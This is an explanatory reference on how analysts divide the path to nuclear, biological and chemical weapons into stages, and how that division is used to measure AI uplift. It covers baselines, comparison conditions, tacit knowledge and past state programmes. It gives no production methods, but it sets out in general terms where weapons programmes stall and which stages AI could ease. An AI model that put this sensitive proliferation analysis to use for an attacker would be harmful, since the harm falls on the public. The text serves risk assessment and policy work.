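# Stages on the path to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and how they are used to judge what AI changes

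## What the stages are and what question they answer

Analysts of weapons proliferation divide the path to a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon into stages: working out what to make, obtaining materials and equipment, producing the weapon material, turning it into a working device, and getting that device to its target. A state, group or individual has to complete every stage, and some stages are harder than others. The practice predates the debate about AI, and in 1993 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment compared the requirements for the different weapons. Governments and AI companies now use the same stages to judge how much difference an AI system's help could make.

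The question of how much closer an AI model brings anyone to a weapon often arises from a test result, when a developer finds that its new model answers difficult questions in biology or chemistry about as well as specialists do. The score alone cannot settle this, because a person with excellent answers still needs materials, a place to work and hands-on skill, and if lacking one of these was an obstacle before, it still is. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), the programme of a group of evaluators that the Nuclear Threat Initiative helped to convene, says that higher scores on knowledge tests may be weak evidence of increased biological risk where materials, hands-on expertise or laboratory capacity remain the limit. It adds that evidence that a system can troubleshoot failures or use scientific tools may count for more, if this ability lets someone complete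 a step that they could not otherwise perform.

Developers already act on answers to this question, including uncertain ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is a much weaker finding than showing that the models would help, and an assessor has to look at the whole path to tell which of the two applies.

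### Four kinds of weapon

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The four kinds of weapon depend on different things, so an actor is likely to get stuck at different points depending on the weapon.

A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and does its damage through blast, heat and radiation. Even a good design can't work without fissile material, ordinarily plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2007) calls the essential ingredient of all nuclear weapons. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, a study of AI and weapons of mass destruction sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Bajema and Zarka (2025) regard acquiring and processing this material as the fundamental challenge, since it takes vast resources, infrastructure and technical expertise.

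Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or plants. *Biological weapons*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes them as generally having two parts, a weaponised agent and a delivery mechanism. The germ is only part of the weaponised agent, though people tend to picture it as the whole weapon. These weapons rely on living things, which behave unpredictably. They also require equipment and skills that overlap heavily with those used in medicine, agriculture and commercial biotechnology, so much of the relevant activity looks legitimate and usually is.

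A chemical weapon harms through the toxic properties of a chemical. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, from the OPCW, the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that the legal definition covers toxic chemicals, their precursors, and munitions and equipment specifically designed to release them. A chemical with ordinary industrial uses becomes a chemical weapon when someone holds it for a purpose that the Convention does not permit. Toxins, which are poisons made by living organisms, count as both chemical and biological weapons. An actor seeking chemical weapons depends on precursors, industrial equipment and the ability to handle dangerous substances safely.

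Radiological weapons are different from nuclear weapons. The best-known type, the "dirty bomb", combines a conventional explosive with radioactive material and does not cause a nuclear explosion. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, most such devices would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill. The explosive would do more harm than the radiation, and the main effects would be fear, contamination and the cost of cleaning up. Radiological weapons require radioactive material, which hospitals, research facilities and industrial sites routinely use, but the Commission says the vast majority of the material it licenses would not be useful in a dirty bomb.

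### Five stages

The table lists the five stages used in this reference, which closely follow Bajema and Zarka. The last column shows the equivalent step in building a wooden rowing boat.

| Stage | What the actor has to do | The same step for a boat |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Find out what to make and how, through research and design | Choose a type of boat and work out the drawings |
| Acquisition | Obtain materials, equipment and facilities | Buy timber, borrow tools, find a shed |
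| Production | Make the weapon material in the amount and quality needed | Cut and shape enough sound planks |
| Weaponisation | Turn the material into a device that works and can be stored and used | Join the planks into a hull that keeps water out |
| Delivery | Get the weapon to its target and have it take effect there | Take the boat to the lake and row it across |

"Development" here means only the research and design stage, although people often use the word for a whole weapons programme. Many texts have four stages and count production as part of acquisition, so depending on the text, "acquisition" can mean only obtaining materials or also making the weapon from them.

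Each stage is listed separately because it has its own requirements and can fail on its own. Bajema and Zarka stress that each one calls for a different mix of scientific, technical, logistical and engineering competence, and that successful proliferation requires mastery of all of them. Success at one stage is therefore weak evidence of success at the next. A sound design may prove impossible to manufacture, and material of the right quality may never be made into a working device. A general statement such as "AI makes weapons easier to build" is therefore hard to assess. It could mean that only one stage has become easier for one kind of actor, or that the whole path has become shorter, and these call for very different responses.

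The stages describe what an actor would have to be able to do, not whether anyone wants to do it. Bajema and Zarka criticize much of the writing on AI and biological weapons for conflating capability with intent, and note that the two have rarely coincided in the past. They add that a group considering such a weapon will usually compare it with conventional ones, which are easier to get and to control. An assessment by stages can therefore be right about capability and still be a poor forecast of attacks.

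### Uplift and the terms that go with it

The boat example also illustrates the vocabulary of AI assessments. Suppose someone who has never worked with wood wants to build a boat by the summer.

The *baseline* is how likely a given actor is to complete a stage without AI, how long it would take, or how much it would cost. The beginner might have one chance in three of producing planks that fit. A retired joiner would have a far better chance, so a baseline is specific to both the actor and the stage.

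The *comparison condition* is what the actor would have had without the AI system. For the beginner, it might be a library book and an ordinary internet search. The choice of condition matters a great deal because almost any chatbot looks impressive compared with no help at all. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which the participants without a model had the internet and a traditional search engine.

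*Uplift* is how much AI increases what an actor can do, measured against a stated comparison. If half of all beginners with a chatbot produce planks that fit, compared with a third of those with only the book and the search, the uplift at that stage is about 17 percentage points. The chatbot users' success rate alone doesn't measure uplift, since they might have succeeded without the chatbot.

Some writers define "uplift" more narrowly than others. Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, use it only for what a non-expert gains from a model over public tools alone. Bajema and Zarka also reserve it for less skilled actors, and speak of "raising the ceiling" when AI lets skilled or well-resourced actors go further than before. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because it implies an improvement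 that the evidence does not always support. The objection is fair, since a chatbot's confident mistakes could leave a beginner worse off than a library book would. Here "uplift" covers any actor, and *novice uplift* is help that lets people with little training do what trained people already can. For example, a chatbot gives novice uplift if it talks a beginner through building a standard rowing boat, and raises the ceiling if it helps a master boatbuilder design a hull that nobody could build before.

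A *bottleneck* is the stage that most limits whether, or how soon, the whole path is completed. If the timber takes five months to arrive and the beginner makes the drawings while waiting, a chatbot that cuts the drawing from four weeks to one gives real uplift at the development stage, but the boat doesn't launch any sooner. If the drawings had been holding the project up, saving those three weeks would have brought the launch forward. Dividing the path into stages helps assessors ask whether an AI system relieves the stage that is actually holding a particular actor back.

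*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. An experienced boatbuilder can feel when a plank is ready to bend and when it is about to crack, but a beginner who has only read about it may still crack the plank. Arguments about AI rely heavily on this concept because language models work with words. Bajema and Zarka accept that AI can write down some expert insight and suggest troubleshooting steps, but hold that it cannot supply dexterity or the judgement that comes from repeated trial and error. Many of the specialists they interviewed went further, saying that an actor who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes the point more cautiously for biological threats, writing that help with information alone may not overcome practical requirements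 such as access to a laboratory.

These expert judgements leave open how much AI could speed up learning. Someone who can describe a failure to a patient AI adviser, try the suggested remedy and report back may learn in weeks some of what used to take much longer. Researchers would need to measure how large this effect is, and it may change as AI systems change. Bajema and Zarka themselves expect that AI combined with robotics could reduce the need for hands-on skill.

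### Two kinds of AI tool

"AI" in these assessments can mean two different things. One is general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which answer questions, explain, summarise, write computer code and draw up plans. Anyone who can type can use them, and in principle they can offer some help at every stage, even if only advice.

Specialised scientific tools do a much narrower job. They predict the properties of molecules or of genetic and protein sequences, or generate new candidates. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. These tools are most directly relevant to development, and someone still has to make and test what they predict or design. They have also tended to require expertise. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), users of many advanced biological tools must be able to choose the right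 tool, prepare the inputs correctly, write custom scripts and interpret technical outputs.

For this reason assessors have often associated general-purpose models with novices and specialised tools with experts. That association is weakening. An AI agent is a general-purpose model with added planning, memory and the ability to use other software, and the Frontier Model Forum cites recent evaluations in which such agents could already carry out initial steps in selecting and operating biological tools. An agent could let a non-expert make some use of a tool built for specialists, and it could save a specialist much of the labour of making several tools work together. Testing the model and the tool separately might miss both effects. Neither effect makes it easier to acquire materials or do the laboratory work, so the assessor still has to ask which stage was the obstacle.

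### Who uses the framework

Arms-control analysts use the stages to decide where controls would do most good. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts from states with and without nuclear weapons, concentrates on securing and reducing stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, because every nuclear weapon requires one or the other. Governments need to divide limited money and attention among threats, and Bajema and Zarka designed their study for officials with that task. AI developers use the stages to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold, which depends on whether a model gives a non-expert "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research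 or tools)" sufficient to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon reliably. The review criticises the developer for not defining how much uplift is material. Evaluators run the tests on which these decisions are based. Those in the NTI group come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. One reason NTI gives for bringing them together is that differences in method and interpretation can make findings about the same model appear inconsistent. Their programme also states that no capability test, safeguard test or uplift study measures biological risk directly. To draw a conclusion about risk from a result, an evaluator has to specify the actor, the setting in which the actor has the model, and how harm would follow.

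## Defining the case: the actor, the comparison and the stages

Before interpreting any test result, an assessor has to decide who is trying to build the weapon, what that actor would have had without the AI system, and how to divide the path into stages. Two careful assessors who make these decisions differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same result.

### The actor

The actors in most assessments fall into four classes. A novice has little or no training in the relevant science. A trained individual has a degree or laboratory experience but works alone, usually with little money. An organised group can divide the work, pool funds and recruit people with some of the skills it lacks. A state can build facilities, employ specialists for years and keep its own police away from the project.

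Studies vary in whom they count as a novice. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had completed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but no degree in it. For nuclear weapons, they set no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science. OpenAI's earlier trial of a large language model (LLM), described in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), used students with at least one university course in biology. They were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions about students in general.

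It is hard to know whether a trial with biology students overstates or understates the help that a complete beginner would get. It could overstate the help because students can follow technical answers that would baffle someone with no science, or understate it because students have less to learn. An assessor can learn little from either study about a person with no scientific education, except in the nuclear case.

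An actor's training rarely covers every stage. A microbiologist may be an expert at production and a beginner at building a device, so it makes sense to classify the actor separately at each stage. Help from a chatbot can then count as novice uplift even if the person receiving it has a doctorate.

Groups raise a different difficulty because most tests study one person working alone. OpenAI chose to study individuals because lone actors have carried out biological attacks and can be hard to identify, though it acknowledged that groups carried out some others. A group whose members already have expertise in several fields may gain less from a chatbot's broad knowledge than a lone person does. It may gain more from help with planning and coordination, which a test of individuals would not measure.

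Bajema and Zarka expect advanced states to be able to build their own AI models using specialised data, whereas poorer states and non-state groups will probably rely on public chatbots and commercial tools. A test of a public chatbot is therefore reasonable evidence of how AI might help a small group, but weak evidence of how it might help an advanced state. "State" is also a broad category, since a poor state's access to AI may be closer to an organised group's than to a major power's.

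The same answer from a model can matter greatly to one actor and not at all to another. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, set out to design tests that account for this. For a small extremist cell, they argue, the main risk is that a model helps it obtain and weaponise any biological agent at all. For a state, which starts with far more knowledge, the risk is more likely to come from industrial-scale production or new agents. A test with only basic or only advanced questions could therefore miss the risk from one of these actors.

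Experts disagree about which actors deserve the most attention. Ackerman and colleagues argue for including low-skill actors because they are more likely than highly capable ones to attempt a biological attack, have more to gain from a model, and can still do substantial harm. OpenAI similarly warned in June 2025 that its coming models would carry a higher risk of helping to create biological weapons, especially in the hands of people who do not really understand what they are doing, as Axios reported in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). By contrast, the specialists whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed expected capable states to gain the most from AI. These positions are compatible because the size of the gain is only one part of the risk. A small gain for many actors inclined to attack could matter more than a large gain for a state that does not intend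 to use the weapon.

Focusing on novices also has a practical drawback. Ackerman and colleagues point out that the questions most useful to a low-skill attacker may be very similar, or even identical, to those an ordinary beginner asks for innocent reasons. Developers may therefore find novice uplift harder to restrict than help with unusual, advanced work.

### Novice uplift and raising the ceiling

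Novice uplift and raising the ceiling are separate effects, and a model can have one without the other. Suppose a chatbot explains every standard method of boatbuilding clearly and corrects common mistakes. Beginners who use it build better boats, but a master boatbuilder learns nothing from it. Now suppose another chatbot proposes unconventional hulls, of which one in five is a real advance and the rest would sink. A master can pick out the good designs and build something new, while a beginner gains nothing because he cannot tell which ones are good.

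Bajema and Zarka describe a problem similar to that of the unreliable chatbot. Public AI models sometimes give plausible but wrong answers, and users need some knowledge of the field to notice. As long as a model makes such errors, part of its help is available only to people who need it less. If developers reduce the errors, novices may benefit more than experts, even though the model contains no new information.

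OpenAI drew a similar distinction in 2024 between "increased access" to information about known threats and "increased novelty", meaning new kinds of threat. It tested only access, because it expected that models would probably be able to speed up the search for existing information before they could help to invent anything. That seems fair for chatbots but less convincing for specialised scientific tools, which might help experts design something new without being useful to novices. A trial that finds no novice uplift is not evidence that the ceiling is unchanged.

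Some help fits neither description. If a model lets a trained person do in two weeks what used to take two months, that person has gained no new ability but may finish sooner or try more often. Ackerman and colleagues accept that finding or combining information much faster than a person could with ordinary search tools is a form of uplift. Tests that record only success or failure will not show this gain, so an assessor interested in speed has to measure time.

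Comparing novices with experts also requires giving them the same model. In OpenAI's trial, the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. For security reasons, the students used the standard version, which sometimes refused. Any difference between the groups could therefore have come from their training or from the version they used.

### The comparison

Ackerman and colleagues think a model that accurately repeats what is already on the web is unlikely to change what an actor can do. Stewart (2024) makes a similar point in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production*, asking whether a model has a distinct and new role or is repackaging material that a user could find online. He also asks, more specifically, whether the model can pass on tacit knowledge.

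The size of the uplift can depend almost entirely on the alternative it is measured against. In the boat example, half of the beginners produce planks that fit when they use a new chatbot. The figures below are invented.

| What the beginners would have had instead | Success rate with that alternative | Difference with the new chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No help at all | 10% | 40 points higher |
| A library book and an ordinary internet search | 33% | 17 points higher |
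| The same developer's previous chatbot | 45% | 5 points higher |
| A free open-weight model | 47% | 3 points higher |
| Lessons from a hired boatbuilder | 80% | 30 points lower |

The chatbot's own result is the same in every row. A newspaper could accurately report that the chatbot makes beginners five times as likely to succeed, and the developer could reply, also accurately, that it adds almost nothing to what is already available.

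The usual comparison is with internet search, which is a more demanding baseline than it may appear. Batalis (2024) observes in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that scientists write their papers so that others can repeat the work, and that detailed guides and instructional videos are widely available. OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to reach through ordinary search than it had expected. A chatbot that only saves its user from reading several papers may therefore show little uplift in accuracy over search.

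"Internet search" has also become ambiguous. OpenAI told the participants without GPT-4 that it would disqualify them for using any generative AI, including the AI features that search engines had begun to offer. Without that rule, the trial would have compared one AI system with another. An assessor now has to state whether the search condition includes AI-written answers. Including them comes closer to what someone would find when looking something up, but the comparison then no longer shows what AI as a whole has added.

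Comparing a new release with an earlier model shows what the release adds, which helps a developer decide whether to keep its existing safeguards. But a developer that compares each release only with the previous one could approve every release without noticing the total increase. In the boat example, the developer's first chatbot might have raised the success rate from 33 to 37 per cent, the next to 41, the next to 45 and the newest to 50. No release adds more than five points, but together they add seventeen.

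An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its files so that anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already made, so if an open-weight model gives the same help as a new chatbot, withholding the chatbot may achieve little. But if every developer compares its model with what others have released, each can truthfully report a small contribution while the general level of help keeps rising. The comparison must also account for safeguards. Stewart notes that someone running an open model can leave out the separate filter that checks its answers. A less able model that always answers may be more useful to an attacker than a better one that refuses.

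A hired expert is the most demanding alternative to compare a chatbot with, but a realistic one only for actors with money or connections. An expert can demonstrate a technique, watch the learner try it and do the difficult part themselves. But an expert may refuse, ask for more money or go to the police. A comparison based only on the quality of advice would miss that a chatbot is cheap and always available, and that using one avoids the risk of an expert telling colleagues.

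An assessment can also use expert quality as a standard for the model's answers, which is easy to confuse with a comparison condition. Gupta and colleagues ask whether a model's instruction is as good as that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. They rightly treat this as a separate criterion from uplift. Even excellent instruction adds little if the actor could have got equally good instruction elsewhere, while an actor with no other source may gain a lot from mediocre instruction.

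The right comparison depends on the purpose. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release would add to the help already available. A government planning its defences has more reason to ask how much all available AI has changed the risk since before such systems existed, and the older search condition is better for that question. Gupta and colleagues define the alternative broadly, as other publicly available research or tools, though they tested only ordinary internet search. Read literally, their definition would also include a free open-weight model. An assessment that reported both comparisons would be more useful than one that left readers to guess which was meant.

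### Where to cut the path

Published schemes divide the path differently, partly because they serve different purposes. Bajema and Zarka wanted to compare three kinds of weapon. OpenAI needed separate tasks whose answers specialists could score. Batalis looked for points where governments could place safeguards, and she covered laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Stewart was interested in what language models can do, so he sorted kinds of help and gave less attention to the stages of a weapons programme.

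| Scheme | Weapons covered | Parts | Relation to the five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajema and Zarka, September 2025 | Nuclear, biological and chemical | Research and development; acquisition; production; weaponisation; delivery | The same division, under nearly the same names |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Biological | Ideation; acquisition; magnification; formulation; release | Roughly one to one, with magnification close to production and formulation close to weaponisation |
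| Batalis, December 2024 | Biological | Planning and design (ideation, research planning); physical execution (acquiring materials, physical handling); outcomes (release and exposure, potential spread) | Production and weaponisation share one step, and spread after release is listed separately |
| Stewart, February 2024 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Five kinds of help: brainstorming a production process; technical assistance; code for simulations; design of parts; links to manufacturing services | Cuts across the stages, since one kind of help may be useful at several of them |

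Batalis's main distinction, between planning and physical work, is particularly useful for judging AI. Most of what a chatbot produces falls on the planning side, and so does most of what assessors have measured. OpenAI's tasks covered all five of its stages, including release, but participants only wrote answers. A high score under "formulation" would show only that they could describe that stage, and OpenAI cautioned that the trial did not test physical construction.

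Stewart's scheme works best alongside one of the others. An assessor could draw a grid with the stages down one side and his kinds of help along the top, then check whether the model offers anything in each box. The grid would separate technical assistance with a design from technical assistance with a failing piece of equipment. In early 2024, Stewart judged that help with brainstorming would usually be inconsequential, because the information was probably in books and on the web, and that language models could not yet produce working engineering designs. Those ratings applied to the models of the time, so anyone who borrows his categories has to redo them for the model being assessed.

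He also warned that one framework is unlikely to suit every type of weapon, and called for separate work on each. OpenAI's label "magnification", for example, makes sense for living organisms, which multiply, but has no real counterpart for fissile material. The Amazon study therefore uses a different sequence of steps for the nuclear case. A common set of stages is useful for general comparisons between weapons, but each weapon needs its own list of what each stage involves.

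### How a division can mislead

In practice, actors work on several stages at once and return to earlier ones when something fails, although any diagram of stages suggests that they finish one before starting the next. Batalis draws her steps in a line for simplicity, but warns that they can repeat, run backwards or occur in a different order. After consulting ten biosecurity specialists, Ackerman and colleagues went further and replaced the common term "biothreat chain" with "schema", because the process often had feedback loops and alternative routes.

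Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes CBRN risk as "linear", meaning that a malicious person's misuse of a model leads directly to the harm, in contrast to failures that emerge from many interacting systems. A direct route can still involve a great deal of going back and starting again. Chin also acknowledges that each of his diagrams shows one scenario among many.

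An assessor should look for uplift in the repetition of stages as well as within each stage. Suppose a beginner's new boat leaks, and the beginner has to work out whether the planks are badly shaped or badly joined. A chatbot that identifies the cause may save an extra round of cutting and joining. In a weapons programme, similar help could reduce how often an actor has to repeat production and weaponisation. An assessor who scores each stage once, assuming that all goes well, may find no uplift at either.

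An actor can also skip a stage by obtaining through theft, purchase or gift what it would otherwise have to make. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, noted in a 2024 commentary that a state could supply a terrorist group with materials, expertise or other resources. It suggested that advances in AI might mean such groups no longer had state sponsorship as their only option, while recognising that experts disagree about how much language models would help. In terms of the stages, AI might replace some of the expertise that a sponsor would have provided, but it cannot supply the material.

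A conclusion about one route therefore does not necessarily apply to another. For example, a finding that AI gives no help with making fissile material is reassuring only about actors who would have to make it. An actor who hopes to obtain it ready-made has to get hold of the material and escape detection, so security and policing matter more in that case than the difficulty of the science.

Most lists of stages leave out secrecy and organisation because both are needed at every stage. An actor has to avoid attention while buying equipment, working and travelling, and has to recruit people, pay them and keep them quiet. Ackerman and colleagues make operational security, the effort to avoid discovery, a separate category. Their scheme for bacterial weapons has nine categories, divided into 27 elements and 117 tasks. Forty of the tasks, about a third, fall under deciding to pursue a biological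 weapon, choosing a target, adding to an attack's effect or avoiding discovery, none of which is a separate stage in the five-stage list. The count depends on how the specialists wrote their list and doesn't measure how hard each task is. Even so, an assessor who considered only the five stages could miss much of what an attacker has to do.

Help with planning and concealment can also be left out of one test and never covered by another. Ackerman and colleagues collected 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask and kept 1,361. The questions they removed included some about terrorism in general, which they set aside for possible use in other security tests. That is sensible if the aim is to measure biological risk specifically. But if no one runs the other tests, this help goes unmeasured, although a biological attacker could use it as readily as any other attacker.

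Even a state with every skill the stages require may fail to bring those skills together. Bajema and Zarka observe that AI specialists rarely work in the same teams as specialists in chemistry, biology or nuclear engineering, and that bureaucracy can slow or derail ambitious projects.

Dividing the path into coarse stages causes problems when an easy task and a hard one share a label. Batalis's "physical handling" covers experiments, production and weaponisation, so saying that AI helps with it could refer to almost anything in a laboratory. OpenAI's published example of an acquisition task asked participants both how to get equipment and how to carry out demanding laboratory work. A model might be good at the equipment question but poor at the laboratory one. For nuclear weapons, Stewart counts uranium mining, enrichment, reactor operation and the reprocessing of spent fuel as separate steps,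 each needing its own considerable expertise. Several of these would fit under "production", so an average score for that stage would be close to meaningless.

A model's average score can understate the danger it poses as well as overstate it. Ackerman and colleagues imagine a model that fails three-quarters of a test's questions on tacit knowledge, but whose correct answers happen to add up to fairly complete instructions for one weapons-related task. The overall score looks reassuring, but the model could be very useful to an actor held up by that task. They propose grouping questions by task, which would reveal the pattern.

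Dividing the path as finely as possible has drawbacks. Ackerman and colleagues point out that one improvement in a model can raise its score on ten or twenty related questions at once, which makes a single gain look like many. Their full task list could also serve as a blueprint if misused, so they restrict it to vetted users. Published assessments will often have to be less detailed than the work behind them. Outside readers may therefore be unable to check whether the path was divided well, though they can at least expect to be told who did check.

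A workable rule is to split a stage when an actor could succeed at one part and fail at the other, or when AI might help with one part and not the other. It is also useful to record which tasks are essential, because help with an essential task may decide whether the actor succeeds at all, while help with a preferable one only improves the odds. Ackerman and colleagues asked their specialists to mark each task as essential or preferable, and to note whether it applied to every agent, aim and route.

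### What an assessment must state

Gupta and colleagues argue that a study of uplift has to specify its actors, its baseline, the scope of the attack, the scoring and the rule for deciding whether an effect is large enough to matter. They want these fixed before anyone collects data, so that nobody can adjust the criteria to suit the outcome. Together with the problems described above, this gives a list of what a reader should be able to find before turning to the results:

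- The weapon and the intended scale of harm. An actor who wants to contaminate a building faces a different path from one who wants mass casualties.
- The actor's training, with a minimum and a maximum, and the money, time, facilities and outside help available. The assessment should also state whether the actor works alone.
- The kind of change under study: novice uplift, a higher ceiling, or faster work by people who already have the ability.
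- The AI system, including its version, the tools it could use and whether its safeguards were switched on. OpenAI's trial, for instance, gave GPT-4 no web browsing or data-analysis tools.
- The comparison condition and its date, and whether "internet search" includes answers written by AI.
- The route to the weapon, the stages on it, and any that the actor could skip by obtaining something ready-made.
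- The stages that the test covered and how it covered them. Answering questions, writing a plan and doing practical work are different kinds of evidence.
- The treatment of secrecy, organisation and repeated attempts, or a plain statement that the assessment leaves them out.
- The scoring method and the size of difference that would count as important, with the date on which the assessors decided it.

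## Setting the baseline: why the stages differ in difficulty

Uplift is measured against how hard a stage was without AI, so an assessor who misjudges that difficulty will also misjudge the uplift. For states, a convenient starting point is the table of technical hurdles in *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 background paper from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The paper's main judgement about nuclear weapons has held up well. Later writers have objected mostly to its treatment of biological weapons, and their objections bear on AI because they concern how much a person can learn from reading.

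### The 1993 comparison

OTA compared what a state would need for each weapon. Arranged by the five stages, its judgements were roughly these:

| Stage | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Basic principles widely known, but much detailed design information secret; many kinds of expertise have to work together | No advanced research needed for known agents | Relevant knowledge widely published |
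| Acquisition | Most fissile material under guard or international safeguards; some equipment specialised and hard to buy | Equipment and trained staff common in civilian industry | Equipment and trained staff common in civilian industry; some precursors hard to buy |
| Production | Costly and challenging; the greatest single obstacle | Within the reach of ordinary industry | Within the reach of ordinary industry, though some steps are difficult |
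| Weaponisation | Significant technical challenges, even for simple designs | The main challenge: keeping the agent potent | Overlaps with conventional munitions work |
| Delivery | Few demands on accuracy | Potency again; precise delivery is difficult | Needs an effective munition matched to a delivery system |

The three kinds of weapon differ most in production. OTA regarded plutonium or highly enriched uranium as the hardest thing for most countries to obtain, whether measured by cost, resources or risk of discovery. For chemical and biological weapons, it found that civilian industry already employed suitable people and used most of the equipment. The main difficulty with biological weapons came later, in keeping the agent potent through storage and delivery. OTA named no comparable single obstacle for chemical weapons, though it stressed that a state with a stock of agent was still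 several steps from a weapon its forces could use.

Some nuclear requirements were lower than people assumed. OTA judged that designing a first weapon did not require high-performance computers, so computing power was not the bottleneck even when OTA was writing.

OTA also estimated what state programmes would cost, in 1993 dollars. The cheapest way to make one nuclear bomb a year, working openly and unhindered by international controls, would cost about $200 million. A larger secret programme could cost $2 billion to $10 billion and might still fail or be discovered. OTA expected a chemical arsenal of real military value to cost tens of millions of dollars, and thought a large biological arsenal might cost less than $10 million.

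On these figures, a large biological arsenal costs at most a twentieth as much as the capacity to make one nuclear bomb a year. But the biological figure appears to leave out weaponisation, which OTA considered the hardest part of the work, because OTA listed its cost estimates under the production of the material, ahead of its entries on weaponisation. The estimates also assume a state with an industrial base, which a small group would have to do without or pay for. An assessor cannot update them with a price index, because US consumer prices have more than doubled since 1993 while the cost of many kinds of laboratory work has fallen.

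Later analysts have changed little in the nuclear column. In 2025, Bajema and Zarka still put fissile material first among the nuclear obstacles. In the chemical column, the law has changed more than the science. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, and inspectors now regularly visit civilian chemical sites, which OTA could only anticipate when it wrote.

The biological column has needed the most revision. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2012 article that preceded her 2014 book of the same name, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that a programme's success depends on intangible factors such as how it organises and manages its work. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) debated the book with her in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. One reviewer, Alex Spelling, wrote in summary that she accepts that some agents are not very expensive or difficult to acquire, but holds that the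 gap between having an agent and having a weapon is huge. OTA had already pointed to this gap. Her main addition was to explain why money, published science and trained staff so often fail to close it.

### Why the weapons differ

The differences in the table have several causes. Knowing these causes helps an assessor judge whether a change in technology would affect them.

One cause is that the weapons differ in how much they share with civilian industry. OTA noted that there are hundreds of times as many civilian chemical plants as nuclear facilities, and that many of the chemicals used in weapons also go into medicines and pesticides. A country with a drug industry already trains microbiologists and buys fermentation equipment, which a biological weapons programme can use. A nuclear programme has to obtain things that few others want. Because so much of this activity is legitimate, OTA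 concluded that one cannot infer intent from capability in the chemical case, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that several attempts to distinguish civilian biology from weapons work have all proved unsatisfactory. The overlap helps a state far more than a person with no laboratory, so it widens the gap between them at the acquisition stage.

Weapons also differ in whether a partial success can still cause harm. According to OTA, the harm from a chemical or biological weapon is roughly proportional to the amount of agent that spreads, whereas a nuclear weapon gives no nuclear yield unless certain physical conditions are met. A state with half the fissile material for a bomb has no bomb, but someone with a small amount of poor-quality chemical agent may still be able to hurt people. The chemical and biological baselines therefore depend heavily on the level of harm under discussion. An actor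 might have a fair chance of making a few people ill and almost none of causing mass casualties, and a single figure for "success" would hide this difference.

Stages also differ in how easily outsiders can detect them. According to OTA, a secret nuclear programme is easiest to detect when it is producing fissile material, and an undeclared nuclear facility in a country that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty is itself probable evidence of a violation. Chemical production offers few such unmistakable signs. A stage that is easy to detect is harder to complete even when nobody intervenes, because the actor has to spend money and effort on hiding it. Such stages can still go undetected, and OTA acknowledged that Western intelligence missed a large part of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War.

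Living organisms are also much less predictable than fissile material. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers this the main reason biological weapons depend so much on experience. Staff have to recognise when something is going wrong and know how to respond, and they seldom write this knowledge down.

These causes can make the same weapon easier to produce in some ways and harder in others. Biological weapons share the civilian overlap and low visibility of chemical weapons, which should make them easy to produce, but the behaviour of living material makes them harder. A single ranking of the three weapons by difficulty is therefore less useful than it sounds. Jacques Hymans, another reviewer, took her book to show that modern biological weapons are at least as hard to produce as nuclear ones. In her reply, she rejected any implication that nuclear weapons were easier, and said only that the two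 present different challenges.

### What past programmes achieved

The table below covers some of the better-documented programmes. The last column simplifies, since most of them had trouble in more than one place.

| Programme | Scale | Outcome | Stage that held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear (up to 1991) | Many billions of dollars, 10 to 20 times the cost of a minimal programme | Not enough fissile material for one bomb | Production |
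| Iraq, biological | A small covert state programme | No working weapon | Weaponisation |
| United States, biological (ended 1969) | Almost three decades, with full research, production and testing facilities | Weapons that worked but did not suit the military | Weaponisation |
| Soviet Union, biological (covert from 1972) | Five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and plants | Weapons using known agents; none using genetically engineered ones | Development, for the engineered agents |
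| South Africa, biological | A small covert state programme | Assassination weapons, but nothing capable of mass casualties | A stage before weaponisation |
| Aum Shinrikyo, biological | A wealthy sect with a stable base | No usable weapon | A stage before weaponisation |
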